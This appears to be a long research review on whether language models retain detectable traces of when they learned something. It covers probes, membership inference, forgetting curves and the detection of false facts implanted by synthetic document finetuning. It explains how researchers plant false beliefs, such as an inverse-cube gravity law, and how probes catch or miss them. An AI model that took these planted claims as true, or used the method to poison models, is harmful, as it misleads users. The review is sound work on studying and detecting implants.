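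The researchers also had the model generate 20 continuations of up to ten tokens from each token position, and measured how uncertain, varied and long the continuations were. Balancing on these measures lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. This is the most consistent effect in the balancing experiments, and it suggests that the model's expectations about the coming text account for a small part of the signal.

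These results make it unlikely that the probes rely mainly on vector length or on how decisive the next-token prediction is. They are weaker evidence against other forms of confidence. The researchers balanced each group of statistics separately, so a probe could still use output statistics when only activation statistics were balanced. They also balanced only the names used to train the probe, so the held-out names could still differ on the same statistics. During training, a balanced statistic can't help the probe tell early names from late ones, but the probe's weights could still correlate with that statistic by chance, which could raise its accuracy on the held-out names.

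Measures of confidence can also disagree, so there is no single quantity to match on. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures in five Qwen2.5 models: the confidence that a model states, a probe on its activations, and how well its sampled answers agree. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.09 with the other two, which agreed moderately with each other. Stated confidence itself changed with the format of the question. Matching on 13 output and activation statistics therefore controls only for those statistics and perhaps for closely related ones.

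Familiarity also overlaps with the statistics on the list. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to tell from a Gemma model's internals whether an entity is real or invented. They include the entropy of intermediate predictions and the length of the name's input vector, as well as a linear probe and a single neuron. Balancing on similar statistics will remove some of the familiarity signal, but a probe could still detect what remains.

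### How well the model predicts

Jacob Drori's post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* proposes a more specific explanation. Drori fitted a linear map from the activation vector at a token to the logit that Llama-3.2-1B had given that token one step earlier. If an alias ends in "sjd" followed by "hf", for example, the vector at "hf" would show how high a logit the model had given "hf" after "sjd". In most layers in the second half of the model, the map accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these logits. Krasheninnikov's probes also work best in the second half of the same model.

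The explanation depends on recent data having a lower loss, as Drori says. This is plausible because models tend to forget data they are no longer trained on. Retraining on a dataset should lower the loss on it, and so should training for 15 epochs instead of 5. The explanation therefore predicts the same movements along the axis as the fading-trace explanation does, including the larger gaps between recent stages if forgetting is fastest at first.

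The closest reply is another balancing experiment, in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late names on several statistics about the model's earlier predictions. One was the likelihood the model had given to the previous tokens, and the others described how uncertain it had been. The matching had almost no effect on the probes at most of the last ten positions, which is good evidence that they weren't simply measuring how well the model had predicted the prompt so far.

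A broader version of the loss explanation is still possible. The probes work on prompts such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and the researchers' statistics describe the model's predictions on these prompts, not how well it still predicts the facts it learned about each name. The model may remember one person's birth date and have forgotten another's, yet give equally vague answers about what their aliases mean. If its activations reflect how much it can recall about each name, a probe could use that to separate late names from early ones. A more direct control would match early and late names by the model's loss on their original training questions.

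### What remains after mixed training

After the sixth stage, the researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six datasets shuffled together, so every name last appeared in the final epoch. If the axis measured only the time of latest exposure, the centroids should have merged and probe accuracy should have fallen to 50%, as happened when the researchers mixed all the data from the start.

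The centroids moved closer together but kept their original order. Probes still separated stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy for the random aliases, down from over 90%, and about 60% for the natural phrases, down from about 80%. With about 1,000 held-out names in each test, random variation would shift these accuracies by only a point or two. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, the distance between early and late random aliases shrank by roughly three quarters, from about 2.6 standard deviations to 0.7.

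Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider whether the axis might measure the average time of all exposures. The middles of stages 1 and 6 are about 2,100 weight updates apart. After m epochs of mixed training, only 5 of each name's 5 + m epochs of exposure differ between the stages, so the gap between the averages is

gap = 2,100 × 5 / (5 + m)

It falls to 1,050 updates after 5 mixed epochs and to 300 after 30. If this interpretation were correct, the signal should keep weakening throughout, but accuracy mostly levelled off after the first few epochs. The researchers doubt this interpretation too.

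They suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to erase a difference that doesn't harm its predictions. The early part of mixed training would remove whatever depends on how recently or how thoroughly the model was trained on each name. The remaining difference would be a by-product of the path the weights took. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models trained on artificial sequences. When fine-tuning data left out some of the rules that generate the sequences, the models' behaviour changed quickly but their internal representations drifted slowly. Slow drift could explain why a trace of training order outlasts the differences in behaviour, but it doesn't obviously explain why the trace would stop declining.

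The 90% accuracy right after the sixth stage may therefore combine a large temporary signal with a smaller lasting one. Recency, familiarity and low loss could all explain the temporary part. They are less likely to explain the lasting part, because 30 epochs of equal training should leave the model about equally familiar with all the names and about equally good at predicting text about them.

### Names with the same history

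The experiment that put every person in both stages kept familiarity with a name from revealing which stage a question came from. Accuracy dropped to about 60%, as one would expect if most of the usual signal comes from names.

Loss is a less convincing explanation for this result. The model had more time to forget the answers from the first stage than those from the second. If the activations at the end of a training question reflect how well the model can answer it, a probe should have been able to use this difference. However, the model may have forgotten little, because the second stage continued to train it on the same people, and answers about one person are related. For example, someone who lived in Europe probably had a European nationality. Measuring the loss on both sets of questions would show whether this was a fair test of the loss explanation.

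Mixed training eliminated this weaker signal but not the one for names, so the signal that persists is unlikely to be a set of timestamps on individual training examples. This is also evidence against the idea that everything a model learns late leaves a lasting trace.

### Could training reward a record of recency?

If the direction that the runs share existed before fine-tuning, something in pretraining must have produced it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest one possible cause, which is that training data might be bursty, meaning that documents on the same topic tend to appear close together in training. If a model trains on many articles about one hurricane within a few hundred updates, what it learned from them is more likely to help it predict the next article about a storm than what it learned about storms much earlier. A model that could favour recently learned information would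 predict that article better, so training would reward it for keeping track of recency. The researchers adapt this idea from an explanation of in-context learning, the ability of models to pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt.

They also point out the main weakness, that the order of pretraining data would have to be non-random. If developers shuffle the documents thoroughly, recent exposure doesn't help predict what comes next. Complete shuffling has become less typical, though. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), of the chip company Cerebras, note that developers now commonly end pretraining with special phases, in which they can concentrate high-quality data. But one planned change near the end of training differs from the hurricane example, because for recency to be useful repeatedly, topics would have to keep arriving in clusters and then fading.

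Even with bursty data, a separate record of recency might not help a model. Every weight update already makes text like the latest batch more probable. A model that has just trained on hurricane articles will predict the next one better, whether or not its activations mark the information as recent. To be useful, a recency signal would have to improve predictions beyond what the updates already achieve.

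A simpler explanation is that models track how familiar a name is, which helps prediction even when the training data are in random order. A model predicts best by drawing on stored facts after a name it has seen often and making a generic guess after an unknown one. Pretraining could therefore create a familiarity direction, and sequential fine-tuning could then spread new names along it according to how much the model has forgotten. To separate this explanation from the burstiness hypothesis, researchers could pretrain two small models on the same documents, one in shuffled order and one with topics in clusters, and then fine-tune both in the six stages. The signal should be stronger in the model trained on clusters if the burstiness hypothesis is right, and clear in both models if the familiarity explanation is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list as an open question whether the encoding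 would emerge at all when a model trains from scratch.

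## Does pretraining leave a record of its order too?

Krasheninnikov's team compared fine-tuning stages with one another, so their results don't show whether a probe could tell a fine-tuned fact from a pretrained one. That is the comparison that matters for an implanted claim like the 450°F oven temperature. They think their method might work on pretraining data too. The axis through stages 5 and 6 also put the four older datasets in order, so someone who can fine-tune a model might be able to build a similar axis and recover the order of its pretraining data. They leave this to future work.

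A direct comparison would have several confounds. Pretraining usually presents a well-known fact many times in varied text, while fine-tuning presents a new one in a short burst, often in only a few formats. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition alone in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B, inserting documents of their own. They compared the result with the released model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions. Training on a scientific paper once raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.023 on average, while training on one 32 times raised it by 0.73.

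Subject matter is another confound. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on also gained 0.042 per token, nearly twice the gain from training on a paper itself. This was apparently because the re-run model had trained on so many similar papers. Planted documents that share a topic or style could likewise change how a model handles related text it never trained on.

Comparing early and late texts within pretraining avoids most of these problems. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the two groups should differ only in when the model was trained on them. The comparison requires a record of the training order, which is available for OLMo and Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Most of the resulting evidence concerns the probabilities that models assign to text, not their activations.

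### Correlating likelihood with training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a developer who suspects that a competitor is selling a fine-tuned copy of its model. The test relies on the order of the developer's training data. Later data should partly overwrite the traces of earlier data without removing them, as on a palimpsest, a parchment where new writing covers an erased text that remains faintly visible.

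The test takes a sample of texts x from the developer's training data, each with the step t at which the model trained on it. It then computes

φ = ρ(log p(x), t)

where p(x) is the probability that the suspect model assigns to the text and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation compares only the rankings. It is 1 if a later text always has a higher probability than an earlier one, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

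Because the developer shuffled the data, a model unrelated to this training run can match its order only by chance. This is true whatever the texts are about, so the researchers can calculate exactly how likely a given correlation would be for an unrelated model (the p-value).

Texts differ greatly in how predictable they are, which adds noise. A standard software licence, for example, is easy to predict no matter when the model trained on it. To reduce this noise, the researchers also tried replacing log p(x) with log(p(x)/p₀(x)), where p₀(x) is the probability an unrelated reference model assigns to the text. This version needed about a tenth as much text.

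The researchers sampled up to a million sequences of 64 tokens from each of five training datasets, which ranged from 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The correlations were tiny, typically 0.001 to 0.1. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 means the later of two randomly chosen texts has the higher score about 53% of the time. At 0.01, this falls to 50.3%.

Large samples make even such small correlations significant. The strength of the evidence depends on

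t-statistic = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

A correlation of 0.01 across 100 texts gives a z-score of 0.1, which is no evidence of a real effect. The same correlation across a million texts gives a z-score of 10, which would occur by chance about once in 10²³ trials.

Some Pythia models trained on a dataset called the Pile, and others trained on a version without duplicates, in a different order. The table gives the p-values for samples of 100,000 sequences.

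| Model | Order of the original Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| Pythia-12B-deduped | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

Pythia-2.8B-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, matches a different training order from the one documented. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that it was probably trained on the original Pile, not the deduplicated version.

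### How well the trace survives more training

The test also worked on most of the 41 fine-tuned models that the researchers took from a public repository, with a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. For Pythia-6.9B, the p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² before fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻¹³² after one developer had trained the model to prefer helpful answers. Another fine-tune weakened the evidence more, raising the p-value to 5 × 10⁻²⁷. The test failed on a few of the smallest models, which fine-tuning had damaged so badly that their loss on pretraining text rose from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

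More pretraining weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily remove it. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the researchers could still detect the order of the first pass with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version that trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of test text to get below 10⁻⁴. They also trained tiny models on children's stories for ten passes, reshuffling the stories each time. They could generally detect the order of the last four or five passes.

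Training order even affects the text a model writes. The researchers generated text with Pythia-6.9B-deduped and counted how many of the text's eight-token sequences also occurred in each training batch. Later batches had slightly more matches, but the effect took a lot of generated text to detect. The median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million.

### A sharp drop, then slow forgetting

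*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), written by a co-author of the test, explains why the test works. In one example, OLMo-2 7B trained on a text once, in the middle of other data. The loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within some 25 steps, then rose and levelled off between 2.50 and 2.55 for the rest of the 200 steps shown. The loss on comparison texts stayed at about 2.75 throughout.

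The low point comes after a delay because of momentum. The optimizer follows a running average of recent gradients (the directions that would lower the loss on each batch), so one batch continues to influence the weights for some time.

If a model forgets every text along a curve of this shape, it will have had less time to forget the texts it saw more recently. Potts shows this for batches from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of one training run. At step 80,000, the model's loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen. A model trained on a different sequence of batches did not show this order.

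The amount that remains at the end of training is

final trace = initial gain × share that survives

The final traces follow the training order exactly if all texts produce the same initial gain and those gains fade at the same rate. Neither condition holds in general. Potts reviews an earlier study of Pythia by Lesci and colleagues, in which early batches produced the largest initial gains but later batches left traces that lasted longer.

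### What exact recitation misses

The 2023 paper that introduced Pythia had reported no effect of training order on memorization. Memorized sequences were no denser towards the beginning or end of training. According to Potts, this result discouraged at least one of the people who later developed the palimpsest test.

Potts thinks the measure was probably too strict. It counted a sequence as memorized only if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For the injected OLMo text, one exposure lowered the loss from 2.74 to 2.52 per token. That made a correct 32-token continuation roughly a thousand times more probable, raising its probability from about 10⁻³⁸ to about 10⁻³⁵. The model would still practically never produce it, so an exact-match test would give the same result before and after the exposure.

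Potts had first suspected another cause, that the Pythia study looked only at the first 64 tokens of each training sequence. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the order effect is strongest at the start of a sequence, so looking there should have made the effect easier to detect.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the strict measure. The researchers followed sequences that Pythia-1B could recite by the end of training. At step 10,000 of about 143,000, the model already ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time, though it could not yet recite many of the sequences in full. The researchers also failed to reproduce 10 to 20% of the recitations on an existing list of memorized sequences. Only a few tokens differed in each, probably because of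 small numerical differences between computers.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that data from later in training has a larger influence on a model's behaviour.

How well a model retains a sequence doesn't depend only on how recently it saw it. Eichin and colleagues compared 32 memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data with 32 rarer ones. They calculated whether weight updates from other data pushed the model toward or away from learning each sequence. For the frequent sequences, other data tended to push away, so the model needed repetition to retain them. For the rare ones, the updates were close to neutral. A rare sequence can therefore outlast a newer one that later updates push against.

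Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, trained models for several passes over their data and likewise concluded that recency alone doesn't determine what models memorize. Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that memorization rates were highest early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle. The models kept most of what they had memorized early.

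### When the latest data are not the best remembered

Krasheninnikov's team kept the learning rate constant, so an update in the sixth stage could change the weights as much as one in the first. Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, so the last batches have the least effect on the weights.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied the consequences with about 600 curves from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. A training re-evaluation curve gives the finished model's loss on each batch it trained on:

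curve(t) = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

The curve has a valley, which marks the data the model retained best. It would be flat if the model retained all batches equally well. In one run, the researchers cut the learning rate sharply after 70% of training. The usual training loss, measured on new batches, kept falling to the end, but the valley lay just before the cut, so the model had retained the later batches less well.

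The position of the valley depends largely on the optimizer. AdamW, the most common one for language models, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and then adds the new update. The shrinkage at step i is the learning rate ηᵢ times a constant λ, the weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of past updates, in which update i counts for

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

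The first factor is small if the learning rate was low at step i. The other factors measure how much later steps have shrunk the update.

If five steps have exaggerated ηλ values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the coefficients of their updates are 0.095, 0.19, 0.38, 0.19 and 0.05. The third update counts most and the last one least, even though no later update has overwritten the last one.

For a given learning-rate schedule, the shape of the curve depends mainly on one ratio,

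τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total training tokens)

which measures how far back the average reaches, as a fraction of the whole run. As τ increases, the valley moves earlier. Bergsma and colleagues got nearly the same curve whether they changed τ through the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. The amount of training data per parameter matters less, though more data makes the valley shallower.

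The coefficients alone overstate the influence of early batches, because an update that once helped with a batch becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes. The researchers therefore added a factor that grows as training progresses. With this correction, the predicted shapes correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98.

The method may also explain a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta ended training on a set of school mathematics problems, which greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on similar problems but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter model's. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model received only about three updates in this phase, at a learning rate already close to zero. It retained almost nothing from the problems despite having trained on them very recently.

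Banaei and colleagues show how the two effects can cancel. They saved their model every 1,000 updates while the learning rate fell steadily to zero over 23,852 updates. Documents inserted before update 4,000 gained 0.084 per token at first, but only 21% of that gain survived to the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022, and 82% survived, so both groups ended with a trace of about 0.018. Over the first 90% of the run, later documents kept a slight advantage, but someone who examined only the finished model could have concluded that it hardly forgets.

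This limits what an observer can infer from loss. If loss contributes to the training-order axis, the axis should track time less closely in models whose learning rate changed during training. The palimpsest test has a similar limitation because it uses Spearman's correlation, which detects only a steady rise or fall and would partly miss a dip in the middle.

### Pretraining in chronological order

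*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) reports a strong recency bias in OLMo-2 13B. The model could more often complete a text from its opening if the text came from the final phase of pretraining, even though it had trained on such texts fewer times. This fits the prediction of Bergsma and colleagues, who calculated that the valley for this model lies in the same phase. But developers reserve this phase for specially selected text, so the kind of text may explain part of the difference. Banaei's team avoided this problem by using a coin flip to choose which of two similar documents to insert.

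These studies measure memory for particular texts, but order also affects which facts a model knows. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a six-billion-parameter model on web pages collected from 2018 to 2025, in chronological order. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024. They tested both on 7,167 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The wrong options included people who had held the job in other years, so a model had to know who held it in the year in question.

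The researchers saved a version of the chronological model after each year of data. Each version was most accurate about the year just before its data ended and had partly forgotten older facts. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on 2024, although its data included that year. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts had an advantage because they recur in every later collection of web pages. A shuffled model therefore tends to know facts about older events best, for reasons unrelated to when those facts appeared in training.

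The chronological model trained on pages in date order, so an event's date coincides with how recently the model learned about it. The shuffled model helps to separate the two, because it was tested on the same questions about the same years but trained on pages in shuffled order. The comparison isn't exact, since the two models trained on different ranges of years. The researchers also finished each yearly version with 30,000 updates at a falling learning rate, normally on pages from its last year, which may have strengthened its memory of that year. The two models scored about the same on general tests of language and knowledge.

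### From many texts to one

An observer who has a model's training data can thus detect the order of that data, but only as a statistical tendency over many texts. Even telling whether the model trained on a particular text is difficult. In Banaei's experiment, the inserted document gained more than its matched partner in 85% of pairs. But comparison with AI2's otherwise identical model identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. However, thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Some short texts were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the researchers identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

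Fine-tuning the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place. But the strength of a document's trace before fine-tuning was only weakly correlated with its strength afterwards (0.32). A collection can therefore remain detectable even as the evidence about each of its documents changes.

A model reading a single sentence has even less information than this observer. It computes its own probability for the sentence but has no second model to show how predictable the sentence is in general. Without such a reference, average log-probability ranked an inserted document above one the model had not trained on in only 52% of comparisons. With AI2's model as the reference, the figure was 77%. Both figures are for detecting whether the model trained on a text, and detecting when it did should be even harder.

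Activations may contain more information than output probabilities, and Banaei and colleagues didn't examine them. Krasheninnikov's probes could place single names with about 90% accuracy, but the model had trained on 20 examples about each name, counting repeats. Repetition also helped in Banaei's experiment, where the share of scientific papers detected at the 1% threshold rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Researchers who implant a belief through synthetic documents typically use thousands of documents about the same claim, so an implanted fact may not be hard to detect even if a single exposure is.

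## Can implanted false facts be told apart inside the model from facts learned in pretraining?

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents for each claim they implanted, all in one burst after the model's ordinary training ended. Linear probes could then pick out most of the false claims, but the most plausible ones looked like genuine knowledge. These results show whether implanted falsehoods differ from older knowledge inside a model, but much less about the effect of learning a fact late, because the researchers designed their main test so that a probe could not succeed by detecting when the model had learned something.

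### How researchers implant a claim

Rowan Wang and colleagues published the SDF method on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025, and Slocum's team built on it. The method begins with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in the ratios of the Fibonacci sequence, the context includes a fictional discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. The context also settles questions that a bare claim would leave open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

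A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes, critiques and revises the documents. Each document is about 500 tokens long, so 40,000 of them total 20 million tokens. Writing them with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80 per claim.

The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a matching bias in the activations. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights, on the mixture, with one claim per model. Models usually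 began to answer in line with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The 24 false claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed | None, because the training data end before the event |
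| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | With reports of the event, but not with general knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | With technical knowledge, though it sounds plausible |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | With basic science or history |

The claim that cakes bake at 450°F is in the egregious class, so it is one of the harder ones to implant. The researchers could partly predict which claims would be implanted successfully from the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. In most of their tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

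### What an ordinary truth probe detects

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe trained on facts unrelated to any implant. They took 200 true and false statements from a database that sorts people, companies, plants and other things into 14 categories. For example, a description of a Colombian airline becomes a true statement with the category "company" added and a false one with a wrong category. They fitted a logistic regression to separate the true statements from the false ones, using the model's activations at the last token in layer 35 of 80. The probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

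They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. A question about cakes, for example, would offer 350°F and the implanted answer, 450°F, and the researchers would complete it once with each. They counted the claim as implanted on that question only if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false. A probe that guessed at random would meet this condition about a quarter of the time.

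The probe met the criterion for most questions in most of the four classes, and failed mainly on the most egregious claims. SDF had therefore made the activations for the displaced fact resemble those for an ordinary falsehood, rather than only adding a new answer beside the old one.

But prompting produced a similar result. For comparison, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model reads before the conversation starts) for each claim and used the most effective one. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so everything the model learned about cakes in pretraining is still there. The truth probe still classified most of the prompted claims as true. When someone argued against a claim, prompted models often gave it up, while models trained with SDF usually kept defending it.

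The standard probe may thus mainly detect which answer the model is about to endorse in its current context. That would explain why it couldn't distinguish a claim stored in the weights from one in the prompt. Consistent with this, an instruction to distrust recent fine-tuning lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF claims.

The result also depends on the format. When the researchers wrote the claims as short conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe found more moderate support for the implanted versions. It also classified many of the false versions as true in the model without the implant, so it was probably unreliable on this format.

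Implanting a false fact doesn't necessarily change how a model represents related facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes truth-probe experiments on smaller SDF models. In Llama-3 8B, the change in belief did not always spread strongly to statements related to the implanted one, and beliefs about unrelated control statements stayed largely stable.

### A probe trained on the implants themselves

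A model might represent an implanted claim as true in the ordinary sense and still carry some other sign that it is false. The standard probe would miss such a sign, because nothing in its training data would have taught it what to look for. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained what they call adversarial probes, which learn from implanted claims with the correct labels. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to save computing power. The procedure was as follows:

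1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each. They also chose 20 facts that they did not implant.
2. They turned questions about all 60 facts into true and false statements and recorded the activations in layer 15.
3. They labelled each statement by whether it is true in the real world. The statement that cakes bake at 450°F would be labelled false, even though the model had just trained on 40,000 documents that assume it.
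4. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the facts and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this until every fact had been the test case.

When the cake claim is left out, the probe can identify 450°F as false only from something the claim shares with other falsehoods.

The adversarial probes detected most implanted falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The researchers conclude that these claims are "linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge", meaning that no weighted sum of the activations separates them from true statements.

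That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Leaving out one fact at a time shows only whether the missed claims share a direction with the other falsehoods. A plausible claim might be marked in a way that only a few similar claims share, which a probe trained mostly on other material would not learn. The mark could also be in another layer. The test used only 60 facts, though each produced many statements, while the activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Krasheninnikov's team had thousands of names for each of their probes and still had trouble separating neighbouring stages of training.

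The misses after the knowledge cutoff are also the least surprising. The model's pretraining data ended before the Assad regime fell, so the model had learned no fact about the uprising's success that contradicted the implanted one. The choice of claims made detection even harder. The researchers started from surprising real events and implanted versions in which these events did not happen, which they note made the false versions seem more plausible. A probe that identifies falsehoods by their implausibility will classify a failed uprising as true.

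The three misses on events before the cutoff are better evidence that SDF can replace older knowledge, because the pretraining data did include reports of what really happened. Even so, an eight-billion-parameter model may have known little about some of these events. They include the supposed extinction of Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, and the reason an Estonian coalition government collapsed. A miss would be easier to interpret if we knew how confidently the model gave the true answer before the implant.

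### Why the test is about truth and not source

The 20 true implants are there to stop the probe from using a shortcut. SDF might leave a strong mark on everything it teaches, either because the model learned the material late or because the documents have a synthetic style. If all the implants were false, the probe could learn to classify anything with that mark as false, and would seem to detect falsehood when it was only detecting which claims came from SDF.

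The table shows four kinds of statement that the adversarial probe was trained on, assuming that the implants were successful.

| Statement | Correct label | Trained on in SDF | Represented as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted falsehood | False | Yes | Yes |
| Implanted truth | True | Yes | Yes |
| Truth that was not implanted | True | No | Yes |
| Falsehood that was not implanted | False | No | No |

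Implanted falsehoods and implanted truths have the same entries in the last two columns but opposite labels. A probe that detected only the properties in those columns would give both the same score. The real probes separated most of them, so they must have used something else. Perhaps some implants were only partly successful, or the model also represented the conflict between the claim and its other knowledge. The documents about false claims may also have differed in style from those about true ones.

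So neither success nor failure of the adversarial probes shows whether a model can distinguish late knowledge from early knowledge. Even if a model contained a clear record of having learned the Dustin Johnson claim late, the probe would have learned to ignore that record because it applied equally to the implanted truths.

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues left the true implants out of the probe's training data, so the probe could treat signs of synthetic training as signs of falsehood. It became better at detecting false claims about events before the cutoff, although two of the five still looked largely like genuine knowledge. It still missed the claims about later events. The researchers conclude that SDF leaves detectable traces associated with synthetic data.

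The improvement is some evidence of a source trace, especially because the probe had 20 fewer facts to learn from. But the change appears in only a handful of claims. The probe also still had to identify ordinary falsehoods that the model never trained on in SDF, so it was not trained to detect source as such. And it still missed the later events. If SDF left a strong mark shared by all its claims, a probe that could use that mark should have detected those events too.

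### What the adversarial probe responds to

To find out what distinguishes the implanted falsehoods, Slocum and colleagues compared a probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They fitted this probe by subtracting the centroid of the false statements from that of the true ones. Each autoencoder feature also has a direction in activation space, so they could calculate

alignment = probe direction · feature direction

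A feature with positive alignment pushes the probe's output toward "true", and one with negative alignment pushes it toward "false". The researchers examined the 20 features with the strongest alignment in either direction. The table gives some examples.

| What activates the feature | Alignment |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
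| Conspiracy theories and unsupported medical claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Labels in classification tasks, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Things that are statistically normal or typical | +0.34 |

A truth probe would be expected to use features for false statements. The negative alignment of the feature for hypotheticals suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like thought experiments, which it can reason about without their being true, but the evidence is only one feature among 20.

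The features for normal and traditional things may reflect the wording of the synthetic documents, which use words for surprise and unexpectedness much more often than web text does. A writer presenting 450°F as the standard temperature will naturally mention that it surprises home cooks. The model may then associate the claim with surprise, and the probe can use that association even if the model fully accepts the claim. The researchers suspect this happened, and they stress that such a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim.

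Implanted truths control for words expressing surprise only if the documents about true facts use them as often as the documents about false ones. If the model that wrote the documents called false claims surprising more often, the probe could still use this difference. The researchers could check by counting such words in each set, or by generating both sets again without them.

The listed features align with the probe's direction, but they may have little effect on the model's answers, as Tiwari's team found for many features that a truth probe weights heavily. The list may also be incomplete, because the autoencoder was trained on the ordinary chat model. If SDF created a new direction for recently learned claims, the autoencoder would have no feature for it, and the list would omit it even if the probe relied on it heavily.

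In their blog summary, Slocum and colleagues more boldly interpret an accurate adversarial probe as a sign that the model's representations "know" whether the implanted claims are true. The feature analysis makes this interpretation hard to defend, because an accurate probe could be detecting that knowledge, the general implausibility of a claim, or the tone of the documents used to implant it.

### How to test for source alone

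A direct test would label statements by where the model learned them and keep truth the same in both groups, most simply by comparing true facts learned through SDF with true facts learned in pretraining. If a probe trained on some of these facts could classify the others, truth could not explain its success. The model with 40 implants already contains a small group of each kind of fact.

But other differences would remain. Facts learned in pretraining appear in many kinds of text written by people, while SDF facts come from documents that one language model wrote to a single plan. A probe might detect this style, or differences in familiarity. Researchers could avoid these differences by using an open model whose pretraining can be partly re-run. They could invent several hundred unremarkable facts, write the same kind of documents about each, and randomly assign each fact's documents to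 pretraining or later fine-tuning. The two groups would then differ only in when the model was trained on them and what else it was learning at the time.

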